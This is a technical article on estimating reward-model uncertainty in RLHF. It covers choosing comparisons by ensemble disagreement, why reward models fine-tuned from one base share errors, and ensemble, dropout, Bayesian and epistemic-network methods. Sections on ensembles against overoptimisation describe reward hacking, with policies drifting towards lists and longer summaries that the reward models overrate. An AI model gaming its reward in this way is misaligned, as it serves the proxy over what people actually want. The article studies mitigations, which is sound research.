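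The ensemble was also small, with 5 members. In a separate test with three runs, increasing it to 100 members raised its final log-likelihood from −0.518 to −0.308, where values closer to zero are better. Preference EKF scored −0.220 with 5 sampled models and −0.255 with 100. Ensembles of 5 are common because larger ones take more computation, but the small size partly affected the comparison.

Of the selection rules compared in *Subspace Inference*, information gain was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as with random choice. Here too, differences between the reward models had little effect on the agents trained on them, which performed similarly whichever method was used. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

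### How these settings differ from language models

The networks in these experiments were far smaller than language models. Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for the robotics tasks, and Lee and colleagues used three layers of 256. Each network also started from its own random weights, which strongly affect its predictions on behaviour the labels don't cover, so networks with different seeds disagree there. This is why Shin and colleagues could get disagreement by changing only the seed. Developers of language reward models instead copy one pretrained network for every member of the ensemble, so the members begin with the same knowledge and similar tendencies.

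The control experiments also started with very little information. Shin and colleagues trained their maze reward models on 10 to 15 comparisons, starting from networks with no information about what makes behaviour good. Nearly any label added information, and disagreement was a reasonable guide to what the models lacked. A reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with far more information.

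The labels were also less noisy. Each benchmark task has a real reward, which the simulated labellers used to judge the clips, and most of them either always answered correctly or made errors at a known rate. People comparing two pieces of text disagree far more often, so a larger share of the uncertainty there is aleatoric. The low noise may also help explain why single-network entropy did well on the four-legged robot.

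Short clips are also quick to judge, and different clips pass through similar states. A clip in the robotics tasks covers 15 to 60 steps, and the reward model learns a reward for each step, so what it learns from one clip applies to later clips with similar states. A language reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, and a label on an answer about tax law does little to help it score a poem.

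Labels for these tasks were so cheap that saving them hardly mattered. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. Text comparisons cost more, so selecting them by disagreement could save more money, but Gleave and Irving gained nothing from doing so with an ensemble of language reward models.

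## Why reward models fine-tuned from one language model disagree too little

Choosing comparisons by disagreement had helped small reward models trained from scratch, at least on some control tasks. Gleave and Irving tested whether it would also help reward models built from a pretrained language model, and knew of no earlier attempt. Pretraining and selection each reduce the number of labels a reward model needs, so Gleave and Irving hoped that combining them would reduce it further, but adding selection did not help. They suspect that the two methods work against each other, because reward models copied from one pretrained network are too similar for their disagreement to reveal what they haven't learned.

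### The summarisation experiment

Each member of Gleave and Irving's ensemble was a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family with 417 million parameters. The members differed in two ways. Each started with its own random final layer, and each learned from about half of the labels, chosen by a separate simulated coin flip for each label and counted double.

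The labels came from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving hid the labels of all 92,858 training comparisons and used each selection rule to choose 4,096 of them, or 4.4%, to reveal. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the rule ranked highest.

They compared three rules for choosing comparisons with random choice. Uncertainty sampling took the comparison with the predicted probability closest to 0.5. The variance rule took the one on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most. Thompson sampling drew one member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. They ran each method with five random seeds and measured how often the resulting reward model agreed with human labels on held-out Reddit comparisons and on 2,284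 comparisons of news summaries. None of the rules was significantly better than random choice on any test set, after either 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

The failure of uncertainty sampling is unsurprising because it favours pairs on which people are divided. Thompson sampling looks for highly rated summaries, but the test measured accuracy on good and bad summaries alike, so its failure is weak evidence about disagreement. The variance rule, however, should have worked. Christiano and colleagues had used nearly the same rule in robotics and Atari tasks, and by Gleave and Irving's count it had saved labels in about three quarters of them.

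### Comparing disagreement with true error

Gleave and Irving wanted to find out whether the variance was a poor guide to the ensemble's errors. They needed the true preference probability for each comparison, which a single human label does not provide. They therefore trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth and used it to simulate the labeller for new ensembles. This made the aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison known exactly.

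They measured an ensemble's error on a comparison as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predicted probability and the oracle's. If the oracle's probability is 0.6, a prediction of 0.7 has an error of about 0.02 and a prediction of 0.9 has an error of about 0.23. They then calculated the rank correlation between error and variance, which is 1 if the comparisons fall in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

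The correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest found. Even at 0.36, the variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Larger base models gave modestly higher correlations. Giving each member its own half of the labels also raised the average correlation, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and the number of members mattered more.

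A correlation of 0.36 is weak, but even a perfect ensemble would not reach 1, because the variance describes the typical size of an error and the actual error on a given pair can be small by luck. If errors were normally distributed with exactly the variance the ensemble reported, and this variance was within a factor of 2.7 of its typical value for two thirds of the pairs, the rank correlation would be only about 0.4. With a factor of 7.4, it would be about 0.7. How far 0.36 falls short of a perfect ensemble's correlation therefore depends on how much the variance differs from pair to pair.

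The rise from 3 to 42 members probably has a statistical cause as well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ members as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. That is 100% for 3 members, 71% for 5 and 22% for 42, so a small ensemble ranks comparisons partly by chance. Gleave and Irving extrapolated from their results that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. The formula is less encouraging, because 42 members already remove most of this estimation error. Adding thousands more models fine-tuned from the same base would mainly measure the same disagreement more precisely.

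### The shared-base explanation

The members' errors have a part that they share and a part that is their own. For a given comparison, the score gap under member $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = \Delta^* + b + e_k,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the true gap, $b$ is the error common to all members and $e_k$ is the error of member $k$ alone. The variance across members depends only on the individual errors. If these are independent and have variance $s^2$, the squared error of the average prediction is about $b^2 + s^2/K$.

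If five members with $s^2 = 0.25$ share no error, their average has a squared error of 0.05. If they share an error of 1, the squared error rises to 1.05, which is 21 times as large, but the members disagree exactly as much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same problem in ensembles of automated judges.

Disagreement can still be a good guide if shared errors tend to be large where individual errors are large. If the members were random draws from the models consistent with the data, the truth would behave like one more draw, and $b^2$ would equal $s^2$ on average. This relationship fails when the members share a base, because they all inherit what it has learned and what it has missed.

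Suppose that each reward model uses the copied network, unchanged, to turn a response into a list of numbers $\phi$, and its new final layer multiplies them by weights $w$. The score gap between two responses is then $w \cdot (\phi_1 - \phi_2)$. If the base network gives almost the same numbers to an accurate summary and to one with a subtle factual error, the gap is close to zero for any reasonable $w$, so all the reward models will give the two summaries almost equal scores, whatever their seeds. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the whole network, so the numbers could change, but a few thousand noisy labels probably don't change them much.

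Too little disagreement is harmful on the particular pairs that all members get wrong. The overall size of the disagreement doesn't affect which pairs the variance rule chooses. If every member's deviation from the average shrank by half on every pair, the rule would choose the same pairs.

Gleave and Irving conjecture that fine-tuning involves a trade-off between needing few labels and estimating uncertainty well. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to a base model that already represents language well. But ensemble members that stay close to the base also stay close to each other, so their variance is a poor estimate of their uncertainty. Members that move far enough away to differ lose some of the benefit of pretraining. Gleave and Irving therefore question the practice of building everything on one large pretrained model, and suggest that several smaller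 models from separate pretraining runs might be better for estimating uncertainty.

They did not test the conjecture by changing the base model. Their experiments show that selection failed and that variance was weakly related to error. A shared base model is one possible cause of both.

### Other reasons why selection might have failed

The oracle test is evidence against the explanation that a poor acquisition function wasted good uncertainty estimates, because it compares the variance with the error directly and involves no selection. The estimates were still somewhat informative. The highest of 16 random, normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.36, the comparison with the highest variance out of 16 should have an error about 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. The variance rule would therefore have picked somewhat harder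 comparisons than random choice, but labeling them still did not noticeably improve accuracy elsewhere.

That points towards another possibility, which Gleave and Irving also raise, that all comparisons in the pool are about equally informative. No selection rule could then do much better than random selection. Their accuracy figures make this plausible. After training on the full set, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels on 61.8% of the Reddit test comparisons. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, so its average confidence was also about 62%. At a probability of 0.62, the Fisher information factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.236, or 94% of its maximum. How divided people are may vary much more from one comparison to another, but a model this weak captures little of that variation. The responses' features could still make some comparisons more useful than others. Gleave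 and Irving propose estimating the best possible result by greedily choosing the labels that most improve held-out accuracy.

Any gain from selection would have been hard to detect. Training on 92,858 labels gave 61.8% accuracy, less than 12 percentage points better than guessing, and 4,096 random labels must already have provided some of that improvement. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 3 points with five seeds. If the selection runs varied as much, a real gain of one or two points would not have been detectable.

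Model size also matters. With all the labels, accuracy on the Reddit test set rose from 60.7% at 117 million parameters to 64.8% at 1.3 billion. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a much larger model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and reached 79.5% on their validation data. Much of a small model's error therefore seems to come from the limits of the model, which even well-chosen extra labels can't remove. Gleave and Irving tested selection only at 417 million parameters, so they could not tell whether it helps with a stronger base model.

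Summarisation may also be an unusually bad case for choosing comparisons by disagreement. The posts cover many subjects, but the task is always to judge a short summary, so a random sample may already contain most of what there is to learn. Open-ended dialogue is more varied. Gleave and Irving name this as a main limitation of their work.

A shared base explains the weak correlation in the oracle test more directly than any of these alternatives do. But even if the ensemble members had been much more diverse, a narrow task, a weak model and noisy labels could have hidden a modest gain from selection.

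### Reward models from separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the experiment needed to test the shared-base explanation, although for a different purpose. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. Some pairs of reward models therefore shared a pretraining run, while others shared only the architecture, the source of the text and the preference data.

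The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. At each size, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 0.8 percentage points for the two tasks with human comparisons, Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual pairs, because two models can each be right 71% of the time and be wrong about different pairs.

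The differences appeared when the reward models judged new responses from a language model. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled a number of responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models ranked the same one first. For summaries, they agreed this often:

| Size of reward model | 2 responses, same run | 2 responses, different runs | 16 responses, same run | 16 responses, different runs | 64 responses, same run | 64 responses, different runs |
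|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 90% | 81% | 70% | 45% | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 89% | 78% | 65% | 39% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 86% | 78% | 57% | 40% | 43% | 26% |

The results for choosing between two responses are the closest to the labelling problem. Reward models from the same pretraining run preferred different responses in 10% to 14% of pairs, compared with 19% to 22% for models from different runs. An ensemble fine-tuned from one base model therefore misses up to half of the disagreement that separately pretrained models would show. The figures for dialogue were similar.

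Larger models from the same run disagreed more. With 64 responses, their agreement fell from 59% at 220 million parameters to 43% at 3 billion, while agreement between models from different runs hardly changed after the first increase in size. This fits Gleave and Irving's finding that the variance of larger models predicted error slightly better. It also suggests that a shared base restricts larger models less, although a clear gap between same-run and different-run agreement remained at the largest size.

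Reward models from the same pretraining run tend to overrate the same summaries. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. Comparing the first model with another from its own run therefore revealed slightly less than half as much overestimation as comparing it with one from a different run.

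Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries every 2,000 steps during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as the policy trained, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. It was also substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs than between models from the same run. A learner that selects comparisons from the policy's current output would therefore have more disagreement to use than one that selects from a fixed pool.

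Separate pretraining did not remove the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a dialogue policy with an ensemble of reward models from five pretraining runs, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Policies tuned with three of the individual members did the same. In summarization, the summaries became about twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.

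The two habits may have different origins. In the preference data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every member could learn to favour length from the same labels. Lists were no more common among preferred answers, so the labels don't obviously explain that habit. The members may have picked it up from the web text shared by all five pretraining runs, or from extrapolating the labels in similar ways. Shared errors can therefore come from common training text and common labels as well as from a common base model.

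Eisenstein and colleagues trained every reward model on a fixed dataset and did not use disagreement to choose which comparisons people would label. Their evidence strongly supports the premise of Gleave and Irving's explanation, that reward models sharing a pretraining run make similar errors. But neither team repeated the selection test with reward models from different pretraining runs, so it is still unclear whether a more diverse ensemble would have beaten random choice on the summary pool.

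### Later measurements of shared error

Reward models inherit tendencies from their base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained from different base models with identical data and settings, and found that value biases from the base persisted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text generated by their own base model. The effect was statistically significant and remained when the reward models were grouped by the preference data they had learned from. All members of a single-base ensemble would share this bias, so comparing them would not reveal it.

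The closest measurement of what a change of seed achieves concerns language-model judges, which read two responses and name the better one instead of giving each a score. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same procedure and different seeds. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. They also convert correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

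$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation of their errors. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding the judge with the second seed increased the effective number by only 0.11.

Hossain and colleagues also compared judges within and across model families. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset and fewer on another. However, each same-family pair was one model with two different prompts, so the comparison is better evidence about prompting than about fine-tuning seeds.

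Models built by different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on one benchmark, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models that share a provider or base architecture, but also between more accurate models, even when their architectures and providers differ. If reward models follow the same pattern, those fine-tuned from a better base model could make the same mistakes more often. This would counteract the increase in disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues saw with larger models, though the two findings are hard to compare because one concerns errors and the other concerns choices among sampled responses.

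Some measurements seem to contradict the idea that reward models fine-tuned from one language model disagree too little. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, partly trained a reward model built on Gemma-2B, added nine final layers beside the original one, froze everything else and trained the ten layers on about 50,000 comparisons. The median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3 on each of four test sets. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied a lot across the layers, so the layers did not differ only by constant offsets.

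The variation in scores may not be informative. Each new layer had 2,048 weights that started at random, and training may leave random differences between the layers wherever the labels don't constrain them. The gap between two responses' scores can also vary widely across models without changing which response they predict will be preferred. Banerjee and colleagues' results show that reward models fine-tuned from the same base can disagree a great deal, but this disagreement can guide labelling only if it is also greatest where the average prediction is worst.

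*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes eight reward models that started from versions of one Llama model and developed distinct preferences. The researchers added them one at a time, choosing each so that the share of models voting for a response came closer to the share of annotators who preferred it. Reward models from one base can evidently differ quite a lot when training encourages it. But these models were trained to represent people who disagree, so a split among them reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and collecting more labels on the pairs they split on would mostly confirm that people disagree.

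### Choosing labels and penalising uncertain rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to resist reward hacking, and most work on language-model ensembles since Gleave and Irving has had a similar aim. The ensemble replaces the single reward model during policy training, and disagreement can lower a response's reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared taking the average score of the members with two more cautious rules:

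$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is member $k$'s score for a response, $\bar r$ is the average over the $K$ members, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. Both rules need the members' scores to be at a common level. Eisenstein and colleagues ensured this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

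Coste and colleagues tested an ensemble of five reward models that shared a base model, training data and settings, and differed only in their seeds. Under the shared-base explanation, such models should disagree too little, but the ensemble still worked well. Coste and colleagues simulated human judgements with a larger reward model and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With the cautious rules, picking the best of up to 12,500 responses never led to overoptimisation, the point at which the learned score keeps rising while the true score falls. Final performance was up to about 70% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

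A single-base ensemble can help when selecting the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses but fail at choosing comparisons to label, because optimisation changes which errors matter. The reward model is likely to overrate the response that scores highest. Much of that overrating can be specific to one member, so disagreement can detect it, and the worst-case rule needs only one member that doesn't share it. Comparisons drawn from a pool have not been selected for high scores, so their individual errors are ordinary in size, and averaging the members already removes most of them. The remaining errors are largely shared, so disagreement among members does not reveal them.

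Diversity among reward models still helps resist reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare it with the starting policy's summary. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The gap was wider when they tuned a dialogue policy under a weak penalty with the smallest reward models. The larger model gave the policy an average reward of −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 with different pretraining seeds. With a penalty four times as strong, the three averages were nearly equal, at 1.43, 1.50 and 1.51. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so these results may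 overstate how well all three methods work.

The two uses also treat an uncertain response in opposite ways. For rewards with a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hahami and colleagues derive the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty on moving away from the reference model. The minus sign gives the cautious version, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. The plus sign gives an optimistic version that favours uncertain responses. Suppose that $\tau$ is 1, one response has mean 2.0 and variance 0.2, and another has mean 1.8 and variance 1.0. The cautious rule scores them 1.9 and 1.3 and steers the policy towards the first. The optimistic rule scores them 2.1 and 2.3 and prefers the second, which is the more interesting one to show a labeller.

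An ensemble's success at resisting reward hacking is limited evidence that it can choose which comparisons to label. Hahami and colleagues point out that a freely tuned penalty coefficient $\lambda$ may be making up for badly scaled variance, and a penalty can work well after such tuning. A rule that selects the highest-variance comparisons depends on the order of the variances, not their scale, and tuning $\lambda$ can't correct the order. The consequences of a mistake also differ. When the ensemble disagrees about a good response, a selection rule wastes one label, while a penalty discourages the policy from producing the response.

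A penalty for disagreement does nothing about an error that all the reward models share, but labelling random pairs from the policy's current output can still expose it. Once half of Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue answers were lists, a labeller comparing two random answers would have seen at least one list about 75% of the time.

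## Methods for building reward models that express uncertainty

Reward models fine-tuned from the same language model tend to share mistakes, so developers who want to use their disagreement to guide labelling have to decide how to make them differ. The models can differ in their pretraining, the labels they are trained on or their random starting weights. Some methods instead use one model with a probability distribution over its weights. Scoring responses takes compute in addition to training. To pick two out of 100 new responses, an ensemble of five full-size networks needs 500 passes through a language model for a single label.

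### Separate networks, adapters and dropout

Pretraining each ensemble member separately produces the most disagreement, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Few developers could afford to pretrain five much larger models just to choose which comparisons humans label.

Bootstrapped fine-tuning, which Gleave and Irving used, needs only one pretraining run. Each member is trained on a random sample of the labels, which resembles another set the project might have collected, so members differ where the result depends on which labels were collected. They may still agree where there are no labels. If nobody has compared two legal answers, the members can disagree about legal answers only because of their random final layers and the side effects of training on other subjects.

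Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids storing full copies. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_k = W + s\,B_k A_k$$

Here $k$ is the member and $s$ is a fixed scale. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, used eight adapters of rank 16, meaning that their thin matrices are 16 numbers wide. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, one adapter has about 66,000 weights instead of 4.2 million, and eight adapters together have an eighth as many weights as the original matrix. Scoring takes no less computation, though, because each adapter changes layers throughout the network and needs its own full pass.

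Each adapter was trained with a penalty that pulls it back towards its random starting weights, so that the adapters would stay different. This penalty may do less to keep adapters different than it does for other kinds of ensemble members. In the usual form of LoRA, one of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so every adapter begins with no effect. The penalty therefore pulls each adapter towards the shared base model, and most of the remaining diversity has to come from the random final layers.

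Dropout needs only one network. *RewardUQ* applied it to direct preference optimisation, in which the tuned policy $\pi_\theta$ implies a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. The researchers applied 20 random dropout patterns just before the last layer and used the standard deviation of the resulting rewards as the uncertainty.

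The spread that dropout produces is a doubtful measure of missing data. Take a linear last layer with weights $w_i$ that reads features $\phi_i$, and drop each feature with probability $q$, scaling up the rest to compensate. If both responses get the same pattern, the variance of their score gap is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2\,(\Delta\phi_i)^2,$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference between the responses in feature $i$. The number of labels does not appear. A feature whose weight 10,000 labels have settled adds as much variance as one with an equal weight that hardly any label has tested. A feature that no label has touched, and whose weight regularisation has shrunk to zero, adds no variance at all, although it is the one about which least is known. This may be part of the reason why dropout did so poorly in Shin and colleagues' control tasks.

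### A Bayesian last layer

Another approach keeps a single network and works out how uncertain the weights of its final linear layer are. The score is $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and the weights start with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Training finds the most probable weights, and the Laplace approximation then fits a Gaussian distribution around them whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there. For a pair whose features differ by $\Delta\phi$, the standard deviation of the score gap is

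$$u = \sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1}\Delta\phi}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top .$$

The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, $p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Each labelled comparison adds to $H$ in the direction in which its two responses differ, so uncertainty shrinks in that direction and stays high elsewhere.

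*RewardUQ* followed earlier work in leaving out the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, because it changes whenever the weights change and the whole sum would then need recomputing. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and 99 labelled pairs each differ by one unit in the first feature only. Without the factor, $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so a new pair that differs by one unit in the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in the second has an uncertainty of 1. If the 99 pairs were all near-ties, the factor would be about 0.25, and including it would raise the uncertainty for the first feature to about 0.2. The simplified formula therefore understates uncertainty by at least half where there are many labels, and it gives a label on a pair whose outcome is nearly certain as much weight as a label on a tie.

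The method takes little compute. Hahami and colleagues say it requires one pass through the network and one multiplication by a square matrix as wide as the feature vector. For 2,048 features, that matrix would have 4.2 million entries.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network (ENN) consists of a function $f_\theta(x,z)$ with trainable parameters $\theta$ and a reference distribution $P_Z$, fixed in advance, from which the extra input $z$, called the epistemic index, is drawn. For a reward model, the function is $r_\theta(x,y\mid z)$, and each value of $z$ gives one complete reward function. The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores of two responses under the same $z$ into a preference probability. How much that probability varies with $z$ represents uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

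The definition of an ENN is broad enough to include an ensemble of $K$ networks, where $z$ is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $K$ and selects a member. It also includes the Bayesian last layer, where $z$ is a vector of random normal numbers that shifts the weights, and even an ordinary network that ignores $z$. The definition does not require the network to follow Bayes' rule or guarantee that the variation in its outputs across $z$ is a good guide to its errors.

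Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simple version, with ten small networks, or heads, and an index drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. Each head has two hidden layers of 128 units and reads the final-layer features of Gemini Nano without altering them. With 2,048 input features, each head would have about 280,000 weights, so ten would add roughly 0.1% to a model with 2 billion. In their tests, widening a single head to as many as 2,048 units did not substantially improve the uncertainty estimates, and adding heads beyond about ten helped little.

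The table compares the methods for a base model with 2,048 features.

| Method | What makes the predictions differ | Additional weights or entries | Full passes to score a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separately pretrained models | Starting weights and sample of text | Four more base models | 5 |
| Five bootstrapped copies | Sample of labels, random final layer | Four more fine-tuned models | 5 |
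| Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16 | Random starting weights | About an eighth of each adapted matrix | 8 |
| Dropout before the last layer | Random patterns of missing features | None | 2, one for the tuned policy and one for the reference |
| Bayesian last layer | Distribution over the final weights | 4.2 million matrix entries | 1 |
| Ten small heads | Random starting weights | 2.8 million | 1 |

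Dwaracherla and colleagues trained their ten heads with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2+\int p_z(dz)\sum_{i}\mathrm{ce}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i\mid z),\,r_\theta(x_i,y_i'\mid z),\,c_i\big).$$

Here ce is the cross-entropy loss for one comparison, and $c_i$ records which response the labeller chose. With ten heads, the integral is the average of ten ordinary training losses. The first term penalises the distance between the parameters and their random starting values $\tilde\theta$. Since each training step used 32 labels, the penalty was multiplied by 32 and divided by the number of labels collected so far. Its influence fades as the data grows.

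Ordinary regularisation pulls weights towards zero, which would make the heads agree even about features the labels don't cover. Suppose that each head is linear with two features and that every labelled pair differs only in the first. A pull towards zero leaves every head with no weight on the second feature, so they all predict a tie for any pair that differs only in that feature. If each head is instead pulled towards its own initial weights, it keeps its random starting weight on the second feature. Three heads with starting weights of −1, 0.2 and 1.1 would then give preference probabilities of 0.27, 0.55 and 0.75 for a pair that differs by one unit in that feature.

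This penalty captures uncertainty from missing data better than uncertainty from noisy labels. Linear regression with Gaussian noise illustrates this, because the correct uncertainty is known. Suppose that a weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and that the labels carry 99 times as much information about it as the prior does. The correct remaining standard deviation is 0.1. Heads that all train on the same labels, with a squared penalty towards their own starting weights, end up with a standard deviation of only 0.01, because the same noisy labels pull them towards the same estimate. With no labels, both standard deviations are 1. Heads trained this way therefore exaggerate the difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Bootstrapping, which gives each head its own sample of the labels, complements the penalty by restoring much of the missing spread. Dwaracherla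 and colleagues and *RewardUQ* both trained every head on the same labels.

### Randomized prior functions

The penalty has to be strong enough to preserve the heads' differences and weak enough to let them learn. Randomized prior functions reduce this conflict by putting the random part where training cannot change it. Each member's score is the sum of two networks,

$$r_k(x,y)=g_k(x,y)+p_k(x,y),$$

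where $g_k$ is trainable and $p_k$ keeps its random starting weights for good. The training loss depends only on the sum. Where labels are plentiful, $g_k$ learns to cancel whatever $p_k$ contributes, and the members converge.

Suppose that the labels imply a score gap of 0.5 for one kind of pair, and that the fixed networks of two members contribute gaps of 1 and −1. The trainable networks then learn gaps of −0.5 and 1.5, so both members predict 0.5. For another kind of pair, which no label covers, the fixed networks contribute 0.8 and −0.6. If the corrections learned on the first kind don't carry over, the two members give preference probabilities of 0.69 and 0.35. If they do carry over because the two kinds of pair have similar features, the disagreement shrinks, as it should. Ordinary regularisation also becomes harmless, because pulling the trainable network $g_k$ towards zero pulls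 the member's total score towards its own random function.

The epinet applies this idea without a full ensemble. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), from DeepMind, describes it as a small network added to an ordinary one:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),z)+\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),z)$$

The base network $\mu$ makes the main prediction, $\sigma^L$ is the epinet's trainable part, and $\sigma^P$ is its fixed random part. The index $z$ is a vector of random normal numbers, so the epinet can produce any number of different functions. A stop-gradient keeps the training of $\sigma^L$ from changing the base network's features. In that paper's small test problems, $z$ had eight numbers and the hidden layers had 15 units. The epinet matched or beat large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation.

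### Checking uncertainty with joint predictions

A developer who wants to know whether an ENN's uncertainty means anything can't find out from predictions for one comparison at a time. Suppose that one model gives two comparisons a probability of 0.5 each, and treats them as unrelated. Another model gives equal weight to two possibilities, that response A wins each comparison with probability 0.9 or that it wins each with probability 0.1. Its average prediction is also 0.5 for both comparisons, but the two models give different probabilities to the combined results:

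| Result | Model with 0.5 for each | Model with two possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| A wins both | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| A wins only the first | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A wins only the second | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A wins neither | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The second model's probability that A wins both comparisons, 0.41, is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. If a labeller prefers A in the first comparison, the second model's probability that A also wins the second rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while the first model's stays at 0.5. A joint prediction therefore shows how much a label would change the model's other predictions, which is the quantity an acquisition function is meant to estimate.

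For $m$ comparisons with outcomes $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the joint prediction of an ENN is

$$\hat P(c_1,\dots,c_m)=\int p_z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(c_t\mid z).$$

The joint negative log-likelihood is $-\ln\hat P$ for the outcomes that occur, and lower is better. If A's true probability of winning is 0.9 in both comparisons, the first model's expected loss is 1.39 and the second's is 1.16. If the true probability is 0.5 in both, the first model's expected loss is still 1.39 and the second's is 1.65. The measure therefore penalises the second model for treating a settled tie as an open question, and the first for the opposite mistake. The expected loss on single comparisons is 0.69 for both models in both cases.

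*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* uses an example with 100 options to illustrate why joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, matter for choosing what to try. Ninety-nine of the options pay out half the time, and the last pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the last option first, because one try shows which kind it is. But every option has the same chance of paying out on a single try, so a learner that looks only at those chances can find the special option only by luck. Joint predictions for two tries distinguish it, because it pays out twice with probability 0.5 and the others do so with probability 0.25. In the paper's synthetic classification tests, most methods were statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned ordinary network on single predictions but differed clearly on joint predictions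 for ten inputs. Methods with better joint predictions also tended to make better decisions.

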